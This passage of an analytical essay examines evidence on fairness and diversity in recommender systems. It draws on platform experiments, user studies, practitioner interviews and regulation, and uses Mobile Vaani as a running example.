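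The formula treats the entire gap between 0.80 and 0.50 as bias. People also return to channels because they like them, so the correction probably removes some genuine preference too.

In the live test, overall watch time stayed flat and emerging creators gained almost nothing. The reported gain of 0.03% is three extra views for every 10,000. But the results table contains an error, because none of the four confidence intervals for YouTube's method includes its own estimate:

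| Measure | Reported change | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of emerging creators | +0.03% | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Share of watch time on content new to the viewer | +0.83 points | −0.08 to +0.10 |
| Share of watch time on familiar content | −0.63 points | −0.04 to +0.06 |
| Overall watch time | +0.05% | −0.02 to +0.03 |

The correction shifted viewing noticeably towards new content if the estimates are right, but we don't know how certain that shift is. If the intervals are right, it had no detectable effect on anything measured.

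The same table has a more usable result for another method, which weakens the influence of popularity inside the recommendation model. It raised the share of watch time on new content by 0.86 points (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.00) with no significant change in overall watch time or in emerging creators' exposure. Because a channel with ten million subscribers can still be new to a particular viewer, correcting for familiarity is better described as a diversity measure than as fairness to creators.

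### Correcting for past exposure

Agarwal, Jaspal and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack*, made a related change at Meta, at the stage where the system picks candidate videos. They give the example of one video that the platform showed 40 times and people liked 20 times, and another that it showed 10 times and people liked 7 times. A system that learns from the total number of likes prefers the first, although the second does better each time someone sees it (70% compared with 50%). The new score subtracts part of the advantage that comes from exposure:

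score = log-odds(shown and liked) − γ × log-odds(shown)

With γ = 0 there is no correction, and γ = 1 removes the advantage completely. In tests on recorded data, a partial correction of γ = 0.65 worked best at finding videos that people had engaged with. In the example, the second video overtakes the first only when γ is above roughly 0.76.

In a live test, the system retrieved 25% more distinct videos, and recommendations that favoured already popular videos fell by 40%. Agarwal and colleagues report that engagement did not fall, but again give no figures. The 25% increase is in candidate videos, so it doesn't show how many of the additional videos people watched.

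The method brings exposure closer to relevance, which is how Biega and colleagues define fairness, but it doesn't guarantee any creator a share of exposure. The smallest creators may still gain little. At Netflix, better predictions mainly helped moderately popular titles.

### Attention taken from the comparison group

When a platform boosts some creators, the extra views have to come from other creators, possibly those in the comparison group. Suppose ten creators get 100 views each, and boosting five of them raises those five to 112 each and lowers the others to 88. The boosted creators appear to gain 27% compared with the others, but if the platform then boosts all ten, each goes back to 100 views.

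Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured this problem on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They tested a new algorithm for promoted videos by applying it to a random half of them, and that half received 56% of the exposure. At the same time, they ran the old and new algorithms in separate pools, each with its own viewers and creators, so that the two sets of videos could not compete. On one of three engagement measures, the new algorithm showed a significant gain in the first test but a significant loss in the separate pools, so relying on the first test would have led the platform to adopt a worse algorithm.

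Separate pools give viewers fewer videos to choose from and creators fewer potential viewers. In a test described in *The Price of Isolation* (2026), creators in a pool with 10% of creators and 10% of the audience received 32.1% less viewing time from exploration than those who could reach 70% of the audience. A fairness policy might reduce satisfaction more in such a small pool than on the full platform, since good matches are scarcer. Other designs keep everyone in one market, but they are easy to get wrong. LinkedIn replaced one after finding that it placed creators in biased positions, according to *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023).

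Chen and colleagues used separate pools, while Hu and colleagues made no adjustment, on the grounds that their experiment involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic. That defence of the comparison is reasonable, because most of the extra views must have come from creators outside the experiment. But it also means the result can't be scaled up directly. If small creators as a group had 10% of all views and each got 3.7 times as many, everyone else would lose about 30% of their views, and the larger creators might then make less.

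### What longer tests would need to measure

Eight days is too short to show whether extra videos eventually make up for the watch time lost at first. Running the Platform V experiment for a year would not have shown this either, because both groups of users could see the additional uploads. Any benefit would have raised watch time in both groups, so comparing them would not have revealed it. A platform would need to run the experiment in separate markets, such as different countries or the isolated pools above, until the new content became a noticeable part of what people watch. That could take a while, because Platform V rarely recommended videos from ordinary users.

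Tests that favour small creators also use follower counts as a stand-in for unfair treatment. A creator may have few followers because they are new, cover a narrow subject or make dull videos, or because the recommender gave their videos too little exposure. Only the last is clearly unfair. The low completion rate for small creators' videos doesn't show which reason applies, since the system may have shown the videos to the wrong people. A better test would compare videos that similar viewers like equally well and check whether some creators' videos still get less exposure. Kuaishou's initial audiences could provide some of the data, if the platform chose part of each audience at random.

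## What users report about varied and fair recommendations

Most of the live experiments above recorded what people did, which can differ from what they wanted. People click on things they later say they didn't value, and they may appreciate variety they rarely click on. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, compared some engaging content to a "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reports. Asking users can correct for this, but survey answers can also be inaccurate.

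### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users about the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

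Users preferred the algorithm's posts to those in a chronological feed, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political posts were also angrier and made readers angrier. Users' behaviour suggests a much stronger preference for the algorithm. In a long-running Twitter experiment cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the algorithmic feed.

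A rule about viewpoints mostly affects political posts, and engagement with those posts was a particularly poor guide to what people wanted. If such a rule reduces clicks, some of the lost clicks may be on posts users would rather not have seen.

Ranking by survey answers wouldn't necessarily make a feed more varied. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 posts each person had rated and built a feed from the ten that person wanted most. It was less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other political side. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the algorithm's feed had.

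People could answer only yes, no or indifferent about each post, so many posts tied. When Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side.

The experiment may underestimate how much people want to see opposing views. Each feed drew on only about 20 posts, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so few civil posts from the other side may have been available. The participants were volunteers from a crowd-work site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

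### Surveys inside the platforms

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* came out of a one-day workshop with 18 people from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items. That may not be typical, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute says the use of surveys in ranking is far from pervasive.

Platforms' predictions of how people who don't answer surveys would have responded can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such a model may still improve a feed on average, but it predicts poorly whether a particular person will value a particular post.

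The wording of a survey question also changes the answers. Workshop participants found that people respond differently when asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, hardly anyone chooses anything below 4, so YouTube has offered mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The workshop report adds that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A survey that supports a diversity policy is therefore more convincing if the platform chose the question before seeing any answers.

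Users' ratings of a whole platform are very hard to shift. In 2018 Facebook redesigned its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In one test, the redesign raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by just 0.5%. If a diversity policy shows no effect on satisfaction, the test may simply have been too small. A test needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could detect its small fall in reported experience only because it had thousands of participants. The user studies below had between 28 and 88 people per group, so they could miss a loss several times as large.

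What users do sometimes moves closer to what they say they want if a test runs long enough. After YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower at three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. The change targeted quality rather than variety, but a diversity policy could affect watch time in the same way if it removes things that people click on and regret.

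### A Swiss news app with opposing views

*Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known user study of viewpoint diversity in news. Participants in Switzerland spent five weeks using an app that carried articles from six German-language news outlets and hid which outlet each came from. In the final sample, 88 people had a chronological list, 35 had a narrow list that matched their own politics, and 28 had a diverse list that covered the whole political spectrum.

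The software gave each article a political position by averaging the positions of the people who read it, with extra weight for those who liked it. The average distance between readers and the articles they read was 0.43 with the diverse list, about twice the 0.21 with the narrow list but only modestly more than the 0.35 with the chronological list.

The three groups used the app about equally and found the news about equally useful for purposes such as understanding society and making decisions. However, the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 points or more on the five-point scale between the diverse and chronological lists.

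The final survey also left out many of the people most likely to have disliked the app. Heitz and colleagues recruited 265 people but sent the survey only to those who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles. They had planned to give the narrow list to 20% of participants, or about 53 people, and the diverse list to another 20%. If they did, about 66% of the narrow group and 53% of the diverse group made it into the final sample. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also mean that more people gave up on the diverse list.

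Heitz and colleagues conclude that the diverse list went with more tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives. They measured tolerance by how far people agreed, from 1 to 5, that they could relate to political opinions different from their own. The coefficients in their analysis suggest a more mixed result:

difference in tolerance = 1.44 − 2.57 × political position

With the diverse list, the most conservative users (0 on the political scale) would be 1.4 points more tolerant than with the chronological list, while the most liberal users (1 on the scale) would be 1.1 points less tolerant. Users exactly in the middle would be 0.16 points more tolerant. The estimates at both ends are shaky because the diverse group had only 28 people. The study also measured tolerance only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. Political knowledge and participation did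 not differ between the groups.

### Less popular songs and films

Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, had 40 Spotify users listen to three personalised lists of 25 songs and choose five from each that they would add to their own playlists. The first list came from a standard recommender. The second used a mild correction that matched the mix of hits and obscure songs to each person's listening profile. The third used a strong correction that guaranteed exposure to little-known songs, defined as the least-played songs that together account for 20% of listening records in the researchers' data.

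| List | Little-known songs | Overlap with the standard list | What listeners noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | – | – |
| Mild correction | 28% | about 16 of 25 songs | No difference |
| Strong correction | 81% | about 6 of 25 songs | Less popular, less familiar |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the lists, and the type of list explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. People tended to like songs they knew, but unfamiliar songs gave them more of a sense of discovery, which also raised their ratings. These two effects seem to have offset each other in the strongly corrected list. The sense of discovery was the best predictor of whether people found the recommender effective.

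The task encouraged this because people were looking for songs to add to a playlist. Someone who wants background music while cooking might care much less about discovery. The study would also fail to detect a loss of half a standard deviation about four times in ten.

*Experiences of Non-Mainstream and Minority Users With Music Recommendation Systems* (2024) attributes most of the complaints in its focus groups with Turkish-origin and Dutch listeners in the Netherlands to the systems favouring popular music. None of the 40 participants had mainstream tastes, so the study provides little evidence about people who mainly want hits. It may be more informative about listeners whom standard recommenders serve badly.

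A larger study of films also found no loss in satisfaction. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) showed 500 people ten recommended films each and asked them to choose one to watch later. For four of the six groups, software had replaced about 21% of the films to match either the popularity or the production budgets of films the person liked. These groups rated their recommendations no lower than the control group did. About 20% of people in them chose a replacement, so the replacements seem to have appealed to them as much as the other films.

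People in this study chose one film from a list of ten and were no more likely to choose from the top. About eight of the ten were films they would have seen anyway, so almost everyone could still find a good match, unlike in a feed that plays one item after another. The sample was also unusual, as 90% of participants came from a Brazilian book-review site and over 95% were women.

The budget correction did little to get people to choose low-budget films. In the two groups that had it, 26 of the 32 replacement films people chose had high or medium budgets. The software was matching each person's tastes, which often included expensive films.

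### Variety that people don't notice

In the Swiss study, readers given the diverse list read articles twice as far from their own politics as readers given the narrow list, but the two groups rated the news about equally broad and impartial. In the newer test at NU.nl, readers if anything rated the more varied lists as slightly less varied.

Most people see only one version of a feed and have nothing to compare it with. Even Ungruh and colleagues' listeners, who heard all three lists in one study, noticed no difference when about nine of the 25 songs had changed. Software may also measure a kind of variety that readers don't look for. Because the Swiss app inferred an article's politics from its readers, a football report that conservatives liked would have counted as conservative. The app also hid the names of the outlets, which readers might have used to judge the selection's balance.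 All three groups already gave the app an average of 4.37 out of 5 for covering a broad spectrum of news, which left little room for improvement.

Long-term fairness is even harder to notice because it depends on the lists other people get. A caller who hears items in the order A-B-C can't tell whether the next caller will hear C-B-A or the same order.

A policy can work without users noticing it. The Swiss readers read more distant articles, and Ungruh and colleagues' listeners chose less popular songs when the list contained more of them. If the aim is to give small creators an audience, it hardly matters whether users notice. An unnoticed change may also be less likely to annoy them. Heitz and colleagues suggest that keeping readers unaware of the experiment may have prevented a backlash.

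But variety that users don't notice won't do much to make them trust that a platform is balanced. The platform would have to tell them about it, and they might believe the message whether or not it was true. Alves and colleagues gave one group the same type of list as the control group, not corrected for popularity or budget, but added a note that it might include lesser-known and low-budget films. This group rated the recommendations 6.12 out of 7 for fairness, the highest of any group, compared with 5.54 in the control group. The rating was 5.97 when the list was corrected for popularity without a note, and 5.53 when it was corrected for budget. Platforms therefore can't rely on users' impressions of fairness instead of measuring exposure.

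### Support for fairness and acceptance of a worse feed

People readily agree with fairness as a principle. Alves and colleagues asked whether it is fair for a system to recommend less popular films "occasionally", and lower-budget films from time to time. Average agreement was about 6.5 out of 7 for both. But the researchers asked only whether this was fair, not whether people wanted it, and "occasionally" suggests that people would give up very little.

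In May 2025, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata asked 100 American adults whether they supported, opposed or were unsure about the idea that social media and streaming companies should try to make their platforms fairer. Their paper, *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems* (2025), gives counts for the survey's questions about behaviour but not for this one.

Even a large majority in favour would have been hard to interpret. The question didn't define fairness, so one person might have had racial discrimination in mind and another small musicians. It also didn't mention any trade-off, so respondents didn't have to say whether they would accept duller recommendations in return for fairness. And it came straight after questions about whether recommendations are equally accurate, and promotion equally fair, for different types of users, which could have prompted people to think of unfairness.

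Respondents' accounts of their own behaviour are more informative. Of the 100 respondents, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Of the 20 who had interacted with content for this purpose, 16 mentioned promoting sources they liked or morally supported. They had made some effort to give others an audience, but liking a video takes a second, while a worse feed would affect them for much longer. People may also misremember why they liked something, and with only 100 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 32% runs from roughly 24% to 42%.

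The survey also shows why engagement is harder to use as a measure of satisfaction, since 68 respondents had deliberately interacted with content to shape their recommendations. Users may like a post because they enjoyed it, but also to see similar content in future or to support its creator.

To find out whether people would accept a worse feed, researchers could let them use both versions for several weeks, explain what the fairness policy does for creators, and then ask which feed they want to keep. The researchers would need to randomize which feed is the default, because people rarely change their settings. According to an internal Meta document quoted in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, 0.72% of people turned on the option to hide like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was already on.

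## How platform managers choose a policy

If a test shows that an exposure floor reduces liked hearings by 3%, someone still has to decide whether that is too much. Accounts from Mobile Vaani, newsrooms and large technology companies suggest that people mostly decide this by habit and negotiation, and that few have a written procedure.

### Editorial rules at Mobile Vaani

The content team at Gram Vaani, the social enterprise that runs Mobile Vaani, decides which topics get their own hours. According to Muskaan and colleagues, the team consults its field reporters, looks at which topics are attracting attention, and considers whether a topic deserves the hours when most people call. This choice may matter more than any ranking rule, because even a perfectly fair division among five aspects of mothers' diets doesn't help a farmer whose topic has no slot.

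Moderators then rate each message. A low rating usually means poor sound, and higher ratings go to messages that are informative, unusual or useful. If a message contains alarming news or an allegation, the moderators ask field reporters to verify it before publishing it. Moderators don't reject opinions for being controversial. Seth (2020), in *The Limits of Design in Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*, reports that only 0.5% of rejections are for objectionable content. Most rejected messages are poorly prepared.

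The managers wanted explicit policies mainly for contentious topics, where callers might choose to hear only their own side. A stated rule, such as a minimum share for each aspect, would also let other people see the editorial policy.

The moderators' record shows why a target could be useful. In the recorded calls, their lists were less varied than a random selection, although Seth, who co-wrote the 2019 study, describes them as carefully building each list to touch on different aspects of a topic. The records cover one topic in one district, so the moderators may have done better elsewhere. Without a target to compare their lists with, they had no easy way of noticing the lack of variety.

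Seth mainly argues that good design can't secure good outcomes unless people also manage the technology in use. Mobile Vaani relies on local volunteers to teach people how to use it. Early on, many volunteers came from human rights groups and cared most about local government, and some discouraged callers from recording folk songs and poetry. Most volunteers were men, who found it hard to reach women. A ranking algorithm could not have corrected this, because it can only divide attention among recorded messages. Guaranteeing women's accounts a minimum share of exposure would have meant repeating the same few messages. Gram Vaani responded by recruiting volunteers from more varied backgrounds and, in one project, by working through women's savings groups.

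The argument rests on one platform, described by an insider, but the examples are specific and the logic applies elsewhere.

Gram Vaani may never have used the fairness algorithm with live callers. Staff still ranked messages by hand in 2019, and Seth wrote in 2020 that the algorithm was "being implemented". *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (Khullar, Panjal and colleagues, 2021) describes the tools that Gram Vaani had deployed. These detected blank recordings, identified the speaker's gender, transcribed speech and picked out place names. Together they saved about 40% of the time needed to moderate a message. The fairness algorithm was not among these tools, and Khullar and colleagues listed ranking and exposure as editorial decisions they had yet to study.

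### Topic coverage at NU.nl

The editors of NU.nl feared that personalisation would narrow the range of topics each reader saw. Verachtert and colleagues responded with the interleaving rule, which later reduced clicks in the live test. Editors could understand the rule easily because it followed the site's six sections. But one of those sections was for games and reader questions and another was called "Other", so the rule put irrelevant articles in many lists.

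The site also had 25 subtopics, but the editors decided not to base the rule on them. Seven belonged to general news, so a reader who mostly followed general news could have seen five subtopics but only one main topic.

That objection makes sense, but a rule could have used both levels by taking subtopics in turn and allowing at most two articles from any main topic. Every list of five would then cover at least three main topics, and the software wouldn't have to find five. Three was also the most common number of main topics in lists from the version that won the live test, though that version didn't guarantee any number.

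### How practitioners set their goals

At Aftenposten, a data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the newsdesk and the recommendation software team decided together that personal interest should make up at most 20% of an article's score. Holzleitner and colleagues explain that one risk of a higher share was that readers would miss important news outside their usual subjects. The live test used two measures of engagement and five of journalistic value, such as how many different articles people opened.

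Clicks and diversity both improved, so the team never had to say how many clicks it would give up for diversity. Agreeing on that could have been difficult. Holzleitner and colleagues note that journalists, sales departments and data scientists prioritise different measures, and that daily article views can conflict with long-term subscriber growth.

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times. Twelve mentioned fixed rules that override or restrict the recommender, and nine brought up diversity. Some rules are mundane, such as an expiry time for weather stories, but others are political. One organisation won't recommend a political programme to someone because they liked another one, since it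 doesn't want to promote a particular persuasion. Different teams at that organisation had written similar rules in different ways.

Another organisation had removed personalisation after six months because it conflicted with the organisation's ethos. A third interviewee had used a dashboard to show colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked for, much as the call records did for Mobile Vaani's moderators. Kareem and colleagues did not interview editors, so these are mostly the views of people who have to turn what editors want into software.

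Large technology companies seem to have less guidance. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. One said there was no compelling standard procedure for trade-offs between groups of users. The interviewees usually started with measures based on intuition or left over from earlier projects, then invented more than five new ones in a typical project. Half had trouble reusing older measures because nobody had documented them properly.

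The interviewees' companies all had specialist fairness teams, but these usually became involved only once a model was in live testing, and most engineers could decide whether to follow their advice. One said they would normally just remove a single input if the fairness team objected to it, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Engineers may therefore make the easiest changes first, whether or not those help most. The interviews date from 2022, and practice may have changed since.

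### Six decisions, in order

A manager who wants a policy they can defend must make six decisions, each of which limits the next. The three-aspect example can illustrate them. In it, 100, 50 and 25 callers an hour reach the first, second and third messages, and callers like A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

The effect of an equal-exposure rule on satisfaction depends on which groups count. Under exactly equal exposure, callers like 262.5 of the 525 hearings in three hours. Suppose group A consists of family stories, and the manager splits it into stories told by mothers and stories told by fathers. There are then four groups, so family stories get half of all exposure instead of a third. Liked hearings rise to about 302, even though nobody's tastes have changed. A manager could make almost any equality rule seem to reduce satisfaction very little by dividing up the popular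 groups, so it is better to choose the groups before calculating their effect on satisfaction.

Whether to use a floor or equality depends on why a group should get attention. If C corrects a dangerous myth, that is a reason to set a floor for C but not for B. If A, B and C are the positions of three parties in an election, equality is easier to justify.

The period must be long enough for the lists to balance out, which takes three hours in the example if all callers in an hour hear the same list. It must also be short enough that the content still matters, so a month is too long if the vote is on Thursday.

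The manager next decides which users will be less satisfied. The Mobile Vaani algorithm's three lists produce 110 liked hearings in the first hour, 65 in the second and 95 in the third, for a total of 270. People who call in the second hour are much less satisfied than the others. If the same people always call at that hour, and the lists play in the same order every day, they account for most of the loss in satisfaction. The manager could avoid this by playing all three lists every hour, each to a third of the callers.

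The manager then chooses a measure of satisfaction to protect and decides how far it may fall before the change counts as a loss. One person Kareem and colleagues interviewed wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform, but could only optimise short-term results such as clicks and plays. Longer-term measures need many users. If 30% of callers normally return within a month, a test needs roughly 8,000 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 28%. That is more than half of everyone who called the platform in the district during 18 months. A small platform may have to accept a wider margin, or ask callers directly how satisfied they are and treat the answers with caution.

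Finally, the manager should decide in advance when to end the policy. A sensible rule might be to end it if the number of returning users falls by more than an agreed margin, or if exposure hasn't moved towards the target after a month. If the policy is meant to keep small creators on the platform, a loss in the first two weeks isn't a reason to stop, but the manager should set a date by which creator departures must have fallen, so that the policy can't continue indefinitely without delivering that benefit.

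### What each manager could defend

The same example supports quite different policies, depending on what the platform is for.

| Manager | Policy | Liked hearings in three hours | Callers out of 300 who hear C | What the manager would need to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead at an entertainment service | Only A | 420 | 0 | Callers don't tire of A |
| Product lead whose callers get bored | A-B-C every hour | 330 | 75 | Callers like repeated A messages at most half as often |
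| Editor of a health service | A floor of 20% for each aspect | 321 | 105 | Hearing C helps people |
| Manager of an election forum | Equal exposure, using the Mobile Vaani algorithm | 270 | 150 | A, B and C fairly represent the rival positions |

The condition in the second row comes from comparing the two lists. Callers who hear only A like 240 of the 300 first messages, and then hear 225 more. If they like those with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, they like 330 messages in total, the same as for A-B-C, so variety does not reduce the total.

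The health editor would have trouble defending equal exposure. Playing A-C-B every hour also lets 150 callers hear C, and it keeps 307.5 liked hearings, compared with 270 under equal exposure. Equal exposure keeps fewer because it also moves hearings from A to B, which does nothing to correct the myth. The election manager can't play A-C-B every hour, because B would get only 75 hearings to A's 300.

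The percentage loss also depends on the manager's baseline. The algorithm's 270 liked hearings are 36% fewer than playing only A would produce. An editor who would require one message from each aspect anyway would use 330 as the baseline and report a loss of 18%. Both figures are correct, so a report to colleagues should state the baseline.

### What the law adds

The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed found legal advice much easier to follow than advice on fairness. Lawyers joined projects early, gave clear guidelines, and explained why when they said no. A specific legal duty may therefore change a recommender more than a set of principles does.

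The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Every year, these larger platforms must assess whether their services endanger things such as fundamental rights, media pluralism and public debate, and take steps to reduce any risks they find, for example by changing the recommender.

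The Act doesn't give any viewpoint or creator a share of exposure, so the manager still chooses between guaranteeing a minimum and equalising exposure. A feed without profiling isn't necessarily more varied, as Democrats' chronological feeds on X showed. These duties concern services that distribute users' posts, so they generally don't apply to a newspaper that ranks its own articles. But *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) points out that some news organisations' licences require them to support a public interest defined in statute.

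Prominence rules would go further by requiring platforms to make selected media easier to find. In April 2026, when the EU and the UK were discussing such rules for online video, YouTube's senior director of government affairs in Europe objected to them in *The future of discovery* (Wheeldon, 2026). Wheeldon argued that viewers should decide what they watch, and that putting government-picked channels first would make independent creators harder to find and make it harder for them to earn a living.

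The second point is arithmetically correct. If the selected channels now have 4% of viewing and the rule raises this to 10%, everyone else's share falls from 96% to 90%, an average loss of about 6%. Creators who cover the same subjects as the selected channels would probably lose more.

The claim that viewers decide is weaker, because viewers choose from what the ranking shows them. YouTube has changed that ranking for its own reasons, as when it demoted tabloid-style videos. The main disagreement is about whether a public body should also help decide.

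The best case for prominence rules is that, without them, the public may pay for programmes that don't reach it. Many public service broadcasters must provide impartial news, children's programmes or programmes in minority languages, which may not attract the most clicks, and audiences may move to platforms where they rarely come across these programmes. There is a precedent in British law, which has long required television programme guides to give public service channels a prominent place.

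However, viewers can still go straight to another channel when a programme guide gives one prominence, whereas a quota in a personal feed displaces other content. Legislators also shouldn't assume that prominence will make people better informed, since the extra news in the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X did not. A labelled row of public service programmes that viewers can scroll past seems easier to justify than a quota in every feed.

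### Who may decide which viewpoints deserve exposure

Whoever defines the groups also decides which views get no guaranteed exposure. Suppose the groups for a discussion of early marriage on Mobile Vaani are the health risks, the law and the experiences of young wives. Equal exposure for all three gives a perfect Gini coefficient of 0, even though people who defend early marriage may never be heard.

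Gram Vaani might well want that result. According to Gram Vaani's *The Mobile Vaani Manifesto* (2019), the platform's mission is to challenge the ideologies and norms that reproduce inequality, including patriarchy, caste hierarchies and neo-liberal economics. A fairness algorithm on such a platform enforces an editorial position rather than making the platform neutral, and Gram Vaani does not claim otherwise.

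Editors have a good claim to make these decisions when they state their mission openly and take responsibility for what they publish. They can check whether a message is true, which no exposure rule does, and they can react within minutes when a subject becomes urgent. Their claim is weaker when people who dislike their editorial line have few alternatives, as Seth describes for Mobile Vaani callers in villages that newspapers and television barely cover. Editors also depend on whoever pays them. Gram Vaani gets most of its income from fees paid by non-profit organisations, and Seth expects that government or corporate advertisers could influence its agenda if it relied on them.

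Users should have a say in the policy because they are the ones who have to listen to what it recommends. But individual controls work poorly for long-term fairness, which users can't observe from their own lists. One person Kareem and colleagues interviewed said that every news site had tried giving readers full control, then abandoned it because editors found it harder to promote what they considered important. This is one person's recollection of a problem for editors, and it doesn't show that readers disliked having control.

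Groups of users can decide together instead. Mobile Vaani had more than 40 groups in 2019, and each could set its own editorial policy. Khullar and colleagues say that a central team may rank messages badly because it doesn't know the local context, and they planned to study whether volunteers would do better. But local control can lead to open conflict, as it did when one club of volunteers elected a coordinator from a lower class. A village majority could also use its editorial powers to keep a minority off the air.

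Regulators can bind platforms that people cannot realistically avoid, and voters can hold a government to account for the rules it makes. But the government is also one of the main subjects of political debate. If it selects which outlets or viewpoints get a guaranteed audience, it will be tempted to choose friendly ones, and later governments will inherit the same power. A law that requires a platform to publish its groups, targets and results is safer than one that specifies which viewpoints should benefit.

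For a small platform with a declared mission, that kind of disclosure is probably enough, and the editors can decide the rest. A dominant platform should have to do more, such as letting outsiders challenge how it has defined the groups. Mobile Vaani had a simple version of this. Callers could record complaints on the line they already used, and staff learned from some of the complaints that volunteers were favouring certain users. But only people who can reach the service can complain about it, and many of the women Mobile Vaani has struggled to reach don't have phones of their own.
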